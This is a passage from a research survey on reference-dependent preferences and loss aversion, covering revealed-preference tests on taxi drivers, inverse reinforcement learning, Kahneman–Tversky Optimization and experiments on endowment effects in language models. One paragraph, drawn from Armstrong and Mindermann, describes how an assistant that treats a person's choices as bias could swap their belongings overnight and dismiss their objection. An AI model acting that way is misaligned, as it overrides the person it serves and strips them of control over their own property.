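Constant sensitivity does make the model refutable again. A driver's targets for earnings and hours divide her possible days into four regions, according to whether she is above or below each target. Under constant sensitivity, her ranking of days within a region does not depend on the exact targets. Suppose her targets are $160 and 8 hours, and she prefers earning $120 in 6 hours to earning $130 in 7. If the targets become $180 and 9 hours, both days are still below both targets, so she must still prefer the first. Under diminishing sensitivity, which also made trading cycles possible, her preference could reverse.

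The running example satisfies this condition, because its weights of 1 and 2 apply to gains and losses of any size. Most economists had treated the assumption as a convenience. Under this assumption, a driver's choices within each region must satisfy WARP, and she must never pass up something better that she could have had in another region. Loss aversion can sometimes explain contradictory choices on two days in different regions, but not on two days in the same region.

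### Driver by driver

Blow and Crawford applied these tests to each of Farber's 21 drivers separately. They first had to make the standard model testable. If a driver's wage is her earnings divided by all her working time, every day's budget line starts from the same point and no two lines cross, so no choices could violate WARP. They therefore treated time spent waiting for passengers, between 25% and 40% of a shift, as a fixed cost and calculated the wage as earnings per hour of driving.

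Only 7 of the 21 drivers satisfied WARP, and most of those 7 had few recorded shifts. The violations were small in money terms. They are usually measured by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove them, which was less than 2% for every driver.

A more flexible model always fits at least as well, so Blow and Crawford adjust for flexibility. They rate how close each model comes to fitting a driver's choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtract the share of randomly generated choices that the model would fit. A model that fits everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. They compare the standard model with one that has targets for earnings and hours, both set at the driver's averages over other shifts. The comparison was informative for eight drivers.

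| Driver | Shifts | Standard model | Model with targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 23 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 37 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 19 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 14 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 19 | 33 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The model with targets scores higher for five drivers and lower for three. Across all 21 drivers, it scores higher for six and lower for eight. For the remaining seven, who had the most shifts, the simulations found no random choices that fitted either model, so neither got a usable score. The average difference favoured the model with targets by 0.03 but was far from significant (p = 0.58). Five of the eight lower scores come from drivers with ten shifts or fewer whose choices fit the standard model exactly, so the more flexible model could only score lower.

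I would not put much weight on the five wins either. In three of them the standard model scores exactly zero, the score Blow and Crawford also assign when their simulations find nothing that fits. Driver 7 gets this zero even though shrinking the budgets by 0.1% would remove every violation of WARP. Driver 12 has the largest win, but the score falls from 0.71 to −0.10 if the target is for earnings alone or for hours alone. These data support nothing stronger than Blow and Crawford's conclusion that neither model is clearly better and that economists should not rule out reference dependence in advance.

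### Choices that expectations allow

Blow and Crawford took their reference points from averages. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory derives the reference point from the choice itself, so it might seem to escape Proposition 1. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, examined what this theory implies for choices without risk. They criticised the reference point as an unobservable extra that modellers can use at their discretion.

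An option x is a personal equilibrium if someone who expects x likes x at least as much as everything else on the menu. Let x P y mean that a person who expects x would not leave it for y. The personal equilibria are the options that stand in the relation P to every alternative, a description that doesn't mention expectations. The main result, shown by Gul and Pesendorfer, is that the theory allows exactly those choices that come from some complete relation, which need not be transitive. Someone who sees only the choices can therefore attribute them to intransitive preferences without using reference points. For the mug and the pen, mug P pen and pen P mug both hold, so the agent may take either, just as it would if it were indifferent.

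Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, defends the stricter concept, preferred personal equilibrium, which most applications use. Under this concept, the agent first rules out every option it would abandon if it expected to choose it, then picks the best of the rest according to a complete and transitive ranking. Freeman proves that three axioms describe exactly the choices this procedure allows.

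- Expansion: an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen when the menus are combined.
- Weak WARP: some reversals of choice between two options are allowed when the menu changes, but the agent can't reverse back and forth as the menu grows.
- Restricted transitivity: where choices reveal which of two options the agent would rather expect, those preferences must not form a cycle.

Freeman also gives a numerical example with η = 1 and λ = 3. A person can take $1,000 for certain or choose gamble Q, which pays $2,900 or nothing with equal probability. A third option, gamble R, pays nothing with probability 1/2, and $2,000 or $4,100 with probability 1/4 each.

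Offered the $1,000 or Q, she takes the $1,000, because if she expects it, keeping it is worth 1,000 to her and switching to Q is worth only 900. When R is also on offer, switching to R is worth 1,050, so she would not carry out a plan to take the $1,000. Of the two remaining options, she prefers to expect Q, which is worth 0, over R, which is worth −262.50. Adding R therefore changes her choice from the $1,000 to Q, even though she doesn't choose R. The theory permits this violation of WARP, but it doesn't permit her to choose the $1,000 over Q and over R in separate pairs and then take Q from all three, since this breaks Expansion.

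So Freeman's reply shows that the theory is refutable and therefore has content, but it doesn't make the reference point observable. Any agent that shortlists options and then picks the best of them could satisfy the three axioms without having any expectations. Freeman also proves a result like Proposition 1 for choices in general. If nothing restricts the reference points, the model fits any behaviour, because each choice can be its own reference point, with utility 1 for that choice and 0 for everything else.

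Separating expectations from shortlists requires changing one without the other. Columbia University's *Reference Dependence*, a set of lecture slides, points out that this is impossible within personal equilibrium, because the menu determines the reference point. The laboratory tests of expectations avoided the problem by varying the chance of a swap.

### What a learning program needs besides choices

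Proposition 1 shows why a program that learns a person's utility function should not estimate the reference point and the weights on gains and losses from the same choices. If an agent kept a mug on Monday and a pen on Tuesday, the program can infer that the reference point was the mug on Monday and the pen on Tuesday. It can fit every past choice this way, but it cannot predict Wednesday's choice unless it is given Wednesday's reference point. This is the problem Broome raised about dividing outcomes too finely, and here it affects predictions.

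The enlarged-outcome specification is therefore testable only if the reference point comes from a source other than the choices it has to explain. The designer could use a log of what the agent held, or a rule such as Crawford and Meng's weekday averages, if the designer fixes the rule before looking at those choices. Another option is to ask about expectations directly, as a 2025 study cited by Blow and Crawford did with taxi drivers. The program should also hold the weights constant on each side of the reference point, since otherwise Proposition 2 applies, and it should check how well the same model would have fitted random choices.

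Even a rule fixed in advance involves judgement. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the expectations that matter are those a person forms after she starts thinking about a decision. If a shopper has wondered for weeks what a pair of shoes will cost, the expectations she formed in that time count. If she first notices the shoes on the shelf, only the price on the label matters. The program therefore has to distinguish between these two cases.

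The program also needs a specification of what counts as a separate good. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who expected to drink six ounces of a premium orange juice and can swap it for eight ounces of another brand that she can barely tell from the first. If the program treats the juices as different goods, it will usually predict that she refuses, because she would lose all of the first juice, but if it treats them as the same good, it will predict that she swaps to gain two ounces.

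## Methods that infer utilities from reference-dependent choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function, which represents what someone wants, from their behaviour. This requires an assumption about how what the person wants leads to what they do.

Many methods assume that the person always takes the best action. Others assume Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a in s, and β measures how reliably they pick the best action. With two options and no later consequences, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A loss-averse owner's choices fit neither assumption unless the reward depends on the endowment.

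### One policy, many explanations

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the step from reward to behaviour a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, mistakes and biases. An inference program is given the person's policy π and searches for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem shows that every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, since a planner can ignore the reward and always return π. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the program can predict everything the person will do.

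At least four pairs fit the mug-and-pen agent.

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant maximising this reward does for a mug owner |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Keeping 0, mug for pen −4, pen for mug −7 | Leaves the mug alone |
| Doubles losses, then picks the best option | Mug 5, pen 6 | Replaces the mug with the pen |
| Repeats the agent's habits, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
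| Picks the worst option | Keeping 0, mug for pen +4, pen for mug +7 | Swaps the objects back and forth, earning 11 per round trip |

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the last two rows, which are implausible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any pair that fits lets us compute π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The habit-repeating planner with zero reward contains little besides π, so it is one of the simplest. The worst-option row only reverses two signs in the first row, so the two are about equally simple.

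A believable account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to state how large each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number shifts people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments and present it as a conjecture.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the two believable rows, because both need the same three numbers: the plain values 5 and 6, and a loss weight of 2. They differ only in whether the loss weight belongs to the reward or to the planner.

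Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer utilities from choices, a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Recent methods still rely on such assumptions. For example, Abels and colleagues count a tendency to repeat earlier actions as an error.

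Evidence about how someone reached a decision could help us infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want Bob to win and think his are. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same call, but we could tell them apart if we saw whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence. We have this kind of evidence for mug owners from the experiment that removed the endowment effect by changing the order in which people thought of reasons.

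### Prospect theory inside the planner

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to infer a prospect-theory agent's parameters from its actions. Their agent values an outcome y relative to a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊(y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y is above y₀, and −k₋(y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise.

When the two exponents are equal, k₋/k₊ is the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Exponents below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity.

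The agent applies v to surprises instead of rewards. A surprise is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the agent had expected. The agent adjusts its expected values until v averages zero. If a gamble pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, and v counts losses double with both exponents equal to 1, the agent's expected value Q satisfies 10 − Q = 2Q. The gamble is then worth $3.33 to the agent instead of its average payoff of $5.

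Ratliff and Mazumdar set y₀ to zero in their examples, but because v acts on surprises, the agent's own forecast serves as its reference point. Once the agent has learned to expect a guaranteed outcome, that outcome brings no surprise, so the weights on gains and losses have no effect. An agent with plain values of 5 for the mug and 6 for the pen would therefore make the swap. The method can't reproduce the refusals to swap unless the designer puts the effect of ownership into the reward.

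In tests on simulated agents moving through a grid of squares with rewards between −1 and +1, the program estimated each agent's value function from 1,000 journeys. The average distance between the true and learned policies was between 0.010 and 0.047 for the two prospect-theory functions, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. When the program fitted an exponential curve to a prospect-theory agent, the distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct form, but the exponential curve still reproduced the agent's most likely route.

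A second test used Uber data on prices and travel times to simulate passengers in Washington, D.C., who could take a ride at the current price or wait for a better one. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to take the ride, since their satisfaction fell as they waited. The learned policies were again close to the true ones.

Both tests gave the program the rewards, so it had to infer only the agent's attitude to gains and losses. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Closely matching the agent's policy would not solve that problem, because all four rows of the mug-and-pen table match the policy exactly.

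### Learning the bias from demonstrations

A designer who doesn't know which biases a person has could try to learn the planner as well. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) modeled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They needed a further assumption, and tried two. In one version, they gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, and it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the rest. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

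The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a 14 × 14 grid. Some were short-sighted, some discounted the future inconsistently, and some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, but none was loss-averse. The table gives the share of the maximum possible reward that an optimal planner earned by following the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators.

| How the program modelled the demonstrator | Share of maximum reward |
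|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Network trained first on tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that starts optimal and learns planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Network that learns both together from a random start | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% |

The network with the random start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new mazes best of these methods, with 72.4% correct against 63.6% for the network that started optimal. But its inferred rewards were almost useless, so a designer who chose between the two networks by predictive accuracy would choose the wrong one.

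Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a demonstrator's bias improves performance much less than planning with an imperfect network reduces it. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation earned 98.1% and the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. But the exact calculation did far worse with most demonstrators that also made random errors, and earned only 8.7% when the demonstrator was optimal except for Boltzmann noise. Their conclusion therefore holds for systematic biases without noise, whereas real people also make random errors.

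### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much a program can learn about a person's rewards if it knows the person's bias exactly. They simulated eight kinds of biased or noisy agent in small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and calculated the probability the program should give to the true one. Seven of the eight kinds, at the right strength, revealed more about the reward function than a perfectly rational agent did.

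In a driving example, a short-sighted driver's behavior reveals more about their reward function than a far-sighted driver's. A driver who plans far ahead merges the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver swerves out to overtake if they care a lot about speed and merges normally if they don't. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, the program learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions the driver had, but when the driver planned three steps ahead, the program's uncertainty fell by half.

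The exception was "prospect bias", which compresses large rewards and multiplies losses by a constant. Loss aversion can hide information, for example in the choice between the mug and the pen. If an agent has no loss aversion and swaps the mug for the pen, we learn that it values the pen more. If it counts losses double and refuses to swap either for the other, we learn only that neither is worth more than twice the other.

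Chan and colleagues also tested inference with a wrong model of the agent. Treating a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational could give worse results than ignoring the agent's behaviour and keeping the program's initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to get much better results.

An error in the estimated strength of loss aversion, λ, can reverse a ranking, though. Suppose a program learns that the agent would sell its mug for no less than $10 and, when it had no pen, would pay up to $6 for one. To compare the objects, the program divides the selling price by λ. One review of loss-aversion studies reported a λ of 1.96, which makes the mug worth $5.10, less than the pen. Another reported 1.31, which makes the mug worth $7.63, more than the pen. The ranking changes at λ = 1.67.

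### How small errors become large ones

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved which errors a program can tolerate in its model of how a person chooses. They studied optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model in which the person also prefers to vary their actions. With either of the last two models, the program still orders policies correctly if it has the wrong value for the amount of randomness in the person's choices. A program that assumes optimal behaviour can tolerate no errors in its model.

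None of the three is robust to even a slight error in the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, because some large changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. One such change adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. These additions cancel over time, so they can't be inferred from the person's choices.

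Suppose the true γ is 0.95, and let Φ be 1,000 when the agent holds the mug and 0 otherwise. Giving up the mug immediately adds −1,000. Keeping it forever adds −50 at every step, which also has a discounted total of −1,000, so the additions don't affect the comparison between the two choices. If the program uses 0.9 for γ, the discounted total for keeping the mug is only −500, and keeping it appears better by 500. Because Φ can be as large as we like, even a tiny error in γ can produce a difference this large.

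Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about which states actions lead to. This matters for state augmentation because, once the state includes the reference point, the rule for updating the reference point is part of the environment's dynamics. If a program models people as adapting to a new mug in a day when they take a week, its dynamics are wrong, and the theorems don't guarantee that the inferred reward will be close to the true one.

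These worst-case results show that a small error can have large effects, but not how often it will. A program that rules out implausibly large values of Φ would be safer. Skalse and Abate leave models based on prospect theory to later work.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Prospect theory has also influenced the training of language models. Developers often collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable.

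For a prompt x and response y, the method compares the model in training, π, with a fixed earlier version, π_ref:

r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if y is desirable, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

loss = the average of λ_y − v(x, y), where λ_y is λ_D or λ_U according to the label.

The value of r is positive if training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average r over the responses the new model would give, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.5, both weights are 1, and a desirable response has r = 3. If z₀ is 1, then v = σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. If z₀ rises to 3 because the model has drifted overall from its earlier version, the loss rises to 0.5. Making all responses more extreme therefore does little to reduce the loss.

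Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. It averages r over these pairs and uses zero if the average is negative.

KTO's reference point comes from two versions of a model during training, not from what a rater owns, expected or saw earlier. A rater who is used to excellent answers may mark a decent one as undesirable, but KTO receives only the label, which already includes the effect of the rater's own reference point. To correct for that effect, a developer would have to record what the rater had seen before.

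The weights also differ from ordinary loss aversion because they depend on the label, so a desirable response gets the weight λ_D even when its r is below z₀. Both weights are 1 by default. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight on desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. By comparison, Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In one experiment, giving undesirable responses twice the weight of desirable ones reduced the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad outputs may deserve more weight in other uses, such as preventing toxic text.

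KTO matched or beat DPO in most comparisons on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a test of mathematical word problems, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO, and removing z₀ lowered the KTO score to 49.5%. A model trained with KTO on a tenth of the desirable examples could match one trained with DPO on all the data.

These results don't show that the formula describes raters accurately. The curve flattens at both ends, so training largely ignores examples that are very easy or very hard to fit, and some of the hard ones may be mislabelled. Ignoring such examples could improve a model regardless of its raters' psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues say they call such losses "human-aware" by analogy, without claiming that a simple formula captures human behaviour.

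They also prove that preferences between responses don't identify which responses are gains and which are losses. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6 under one reward function, and 1 and 2 under another. Both functions predict the same choices between them, but if the reference point is 3, both responses are gains under the first function and losses under the second.

Another of their theorems shows that when a majority prefers one response and a minority prefers the other, KTO with equal weights moves the model towards the majority's choice, whereas DPO can favour the minority's. KTO's behaviour is useful if the minority labels are errors, but less so if the majority prefers mugs only because more of the raters own one.

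*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate. Both still measure outputs against a reference model rather than the rater's own reference point.

### Whether to remove the bias

Even if a program could establish that the agent's plain values are 5 and 6 and that its planner doubles losses, it would be unclear whether an assistant should act on the plain values. Many behavioural economists would say it should. They treat departures from standard choice theory as mistakes, and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without those mistakes.

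Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach, known as preference purification, in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer might still prefer whichever dish is in front, because being drawn to it need not involve any error of reasoning. Similarly, a mug owner might know that they got the mug by chance, know everything about the pen, and still want to keep the mug.

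Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that purification doesn't require an inner agent. He regards preferences as evidence about what is good for people, so economists can set aside poor evidence without supposing that people have better preferences hidden somewhere. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the economist still needs independent grounds for calling the owner's valuation poor evidence. Asking the owner a week after a swap may not provide those grounds, since the swap could have changed the valuation.

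A different defence appeals to structural rationality, the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever they are about. If someone's preferences conflict by their own standards, correcting them only applies a standard the person already accepts. This defence works only if the mug-and-pen agent agrees that keeping a mug and acquiring one are the same outcome. Even then, consistency doesn't determine the values 5 and 6, because the agent could become consistent by always choosing the pen or by always choosing the mug. To favour the pen, we would have to argue that choices made without an endowment have more authority than choices made with one.

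Whether reference dependence is specified as a bias affects how much control an assistant takes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a program models a person as a bad planner, it can increase the reward it attributes to them by making their decisions for them. Under the bias specification, replacing the mug with the pen overnight is worth a dollar to the agent, and the agent's objection is treated as another effect of the bias.

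Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that a utility function leaves out the values and reasons from which people form preferences, and may force values that people can't compare onto one scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. For example, an assistant that followed a norm of asking before it replaced anyone's belongings would leave the mug where it was overnight, without having to decide whether the owner was biased. The norm is less useful when the owner asks which object to keep, because the assistant must then decide how much weight, if any, to give the owner's attachment to the mug.

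## Tests on language models and trading agents

Language models already advise people on purchases, and some trade on people's behalf. They learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human attitudes to possessions and losses, which would affect their advice and trades. Researchers have looked for these attitudes mostly by giving models the kinds of questions that economists and psychologists gave to students.

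### Buying and selling prices

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models to price small goods such as a mug, a ballpoint pen and a travel umbrella. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just received the item and asked for the lowest price at which it would sell. In the other, they told it that it did not own the item and asked for the most it would pay. The models were publicly downloadable versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, most of them small.

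Without emotional instructions, every model gave lower selling prices than buying prices. Across the goods, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found the opposite pattern with students.

The running example's formulas give a λ of about 0.66 for these prices, so a trader could make $2.72 a round by selling the model a typical item and buying it back. But the same model had a λ close to 1 when Tak and colleagues offered it coin tosses with gains and losses between $5 and $14, so a general tendency to weigh gains more than losses probably doesn't explain the prices.

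Tak and colleagues suggested that the model might read a request to sell as a sign that the owner wants to get rid of the item. They tested this with two more selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the item and wanted to get rid of it. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift and someone else had asked to buy it. They also repeated the prompts while inducing sadness or disgust, either by instructing the model or by altering its internal activity.

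| Emotion | Sells: just received it | Sells: wants to get rid of it | Sells: gift, and someone wants it | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.17 | $3.84 | $4.13 | $7.89 |
| Sadness, by instruction | $4.45 | $3.75 | $4.59 | $7.44 |
| Disgust, by instruction | $3.18 | $2.53 | $3.97 | $4.82 |
| Sadness, internal | $5.21 | $5.23 | $3.97 | $9.95 |
| Disgust, internal | $4.12 | $3.28 | $3.48 | $10.14 |

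In four of the five rows, the gift prompt produced a higher price than the "get rid of it" prompt, but every selling price stayed below the buying price in its row. Tak and colleagues conclude that their suggestion doesn't fully explain the gap. The first row seems to be stronger evidence against it. If the model had already taken the original prompt for a clearance sale, saying so outright should have made little difference, yet the price fell by $1.33. Mentioning an interested buyer should have raised the price, but it fell by $1.04.

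They also suggest that training models to be helpful makes them put fair prices ahead of their own gain. A simpler possibility is that the model estimates a normal range of prices for a mug, then gives the bottom of the range when asked for a minimum and the top when asked for a maximum. Either way, the answers would reflect a preference for fairness or an estimate of mug prices, so a designer who entered 0.66 as the model's λ would not be recording its loss aversion.

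### Loss aversion copied from a prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether a model's λ depends on what it has just read. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the title and abstract of one of the three human meta-analyses of λ, then asked each model whether it would accept each of nine coin tosses. Every toss could win $6, and the possible loss rose from $2 on the first toss to $10 on the last. A control condition had no abstract. They ran 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

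GPT-4o's average λ was 1.09 in the control condition. It was 1.785 after GPT-4o read the abstract that reported a human λ of 1.96, and 1.043 after it read the one that reported 1.07. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.170 to 1.047. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many tosses after the second abstract as after the first, while Qwen accepted only 9% more. When GPT-4o read the full papers, its λ was 1.519 after the first and 1.082 after the second.

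A shift of this size would reverse the mug owner's decision in the running example, because the owner refuses the pen only if λ is above 1.2.

The abstracts presented loss aversion as a bias, so a model that copied it was copying what the text called a mistake. But the prompt also told the models to answer using only the supplied text, which left them little else to base their answers on. Another experiment, whose reported procedure includes no such instruction, is better evidence of imitation. It described a fictitious study in which most people were loss-averse or, in another version, gain-seeking. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse version and about 0.93 after the gain-seeking one, while GPT-4o's was about 1.24 and 1.07, respectively. Whether the fictitious study had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

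The models also misread other people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly the same value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Someone indifferent between the currencies would also make that choice, because 28 is more than 26. But in every session, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred Tenits. An assistant that inferred its owner's tastes this way would conclude that an owner who chose a pen and $10 over a mug preferred pens to mugs.

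*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how they would feel about gaining or losing sums of money. When the layout of the question let a model use other ratings as reference points, its ratings became nearly proportional to the sums. Otherwise, they followed a curve of diminishing sensitivity. Ratings from kimi-k2.5 predicted choices better than a pooled utility function in one study but not significantly better in the other, and ratings from gpt-5-nano did no better than the pooled function in either.

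### An endowment in an auction

Auctions give a stronger test than stated prices, because a bid has consequences under the rules and some auctions have a best bid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) used a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the prize is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Three bidders competed, each with a private value drawn at random from $0 to $49.

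GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid $2.67 below their values on average. Average underbidding grew to $3.40 in the endowment version, where the prompt gave the bidder a starting sum and described the payment as a deduction from it. The average size of the errors, counting overbids and underbids alike, rose from $3.13 to $4.00, but this increase was not significant after adjustment for the 20 comparisons in the analysis (q = 0.10).

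Whether loss aversion predicts higher or lower bids depends on what the bidder counts as a loss. Zhu and colleagues describe the extra underbidding as the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict, which is right if the loss is not winning the prize, because a loss-averse bidder should then bid more. If the loss is the payment, the bidder should divide the prize's value by λ and bid less, as the bidders did. On that reading, with an average value of $24.50, the average bids imply a λ of about 1.12 without the endowment and 1.16 with it.

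The bidders' written plans are evidence against reading these numbers as loss aversion. Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and many planned to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. But GPT-4o stated this intention in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price and 60% for third-price, so it was applying the same habit regardless of the payment rule. Fitting λ to the bids would count a mistake about the rules as loss aversion.

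The other frames did not seem to measure a stable valuation either. A prompt that asked bidders to compare their buying and selling prices reduced average underbidding to $2.17. But a version of the same prompt raised the error rate from 4.2% to about 12.6% in a second task, where students rank schools and an honest ranking is always best. Instructions about personality had larger effects than the endowment. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from bidding slightly below its values to bidding $8.40 above them when it was told to be risk-seeking.

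### Older and newer models

An earlier and broader set of tests suggested that models were becoming more human in their attitudes to gains and losses. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models 16 classic questions, 100 times each. One question, from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, has two versions, each with an endowment stated in the prompt. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between giving up $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer final sums of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain sum in the first version and gamble in the second. A utility function over final sums can explain this only if it ranks the two options equally.

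Six of the 16 questions concerned preferences like these. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of them, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, the larger Claude 3 Opus to four and Gemini 1.5 Pro to five. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, the trend was towards correct answers instead. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings made the preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved the beliefs. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers somewhat more rational, but adding useful information to that instruction did not reduce the biases.

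All twelve models are from the generation of GPT-4 and GPT-4o or earlier, and later results differ. Tak and colleagues found that models that write out their reasoning before answering come closer to maximising expected value, while several models that don't gave nonsensical answers to the coin tosses, such as accepting more often when the loss was larger. In a supplementary test by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average bidding error of only 3 cents.

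These findings need not conflict, because a model that reasons well can work out the correct bid in an auction of this kind, but nobody can derive the correct price of their own mug. The trend that Bini and colleagues observed could therefore continue for questions of taste even as newer models stop making mistakes in auctions. There is little evidence on ownership itself. The mug prices come from small or openly available models, and the endowment-frame results come from models of GPT-4o's generation, so whether the strongest models of late 2026 have an endowment effect is still unknown.

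### Fitting preferences and errors together

The method of Abels and colleagues, which estimates preferences and decision errors together, adds a term for habit to Boltzmann rationality. Apart from occasional random choices, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(βq + bR),

where q is the action's value under the estimated preferences, β again measures how reliably the agent picks the best action, R is 1 if the action repeats the previous one and 0 otherwise, and b is the strength of the tendency to repeat. Other parameters allow for short-sighted planning and for giving less weight to later rounds.

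With plain values of 5 for the mug and 6 for the pen, and with β = 1 and b = 3, an agent that has just chosen the mug chooses it again 88% of the time, and one that has just chosen the pen chooses it again 98% of the time. The method can therefore explain most refusals to swap as habit. But R is always 0 on the first decision, so habit can't explain why an agent that is handed a mug refuses to swap it before it has chosen anything. To explain that refusal, the modeller would have to add ownership to the utility function. Refusals on the first decision would therefore help to separate an endowment effect from repetition.

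Nobody has yet used the method this way. Abels and colleagues applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B playing three games about shared money and environmental damage, but their results still give a reason to distrust prices that a model states in answer to a single question. All three models weighted a partner's payoff about equally with their own in a battery of 15 standard choice tasks, but the estimated weight was close to zero in the games. Statistical models fitted to one game still partly predicted choices in the others, so the choices reflected something more general than the rules of each game.

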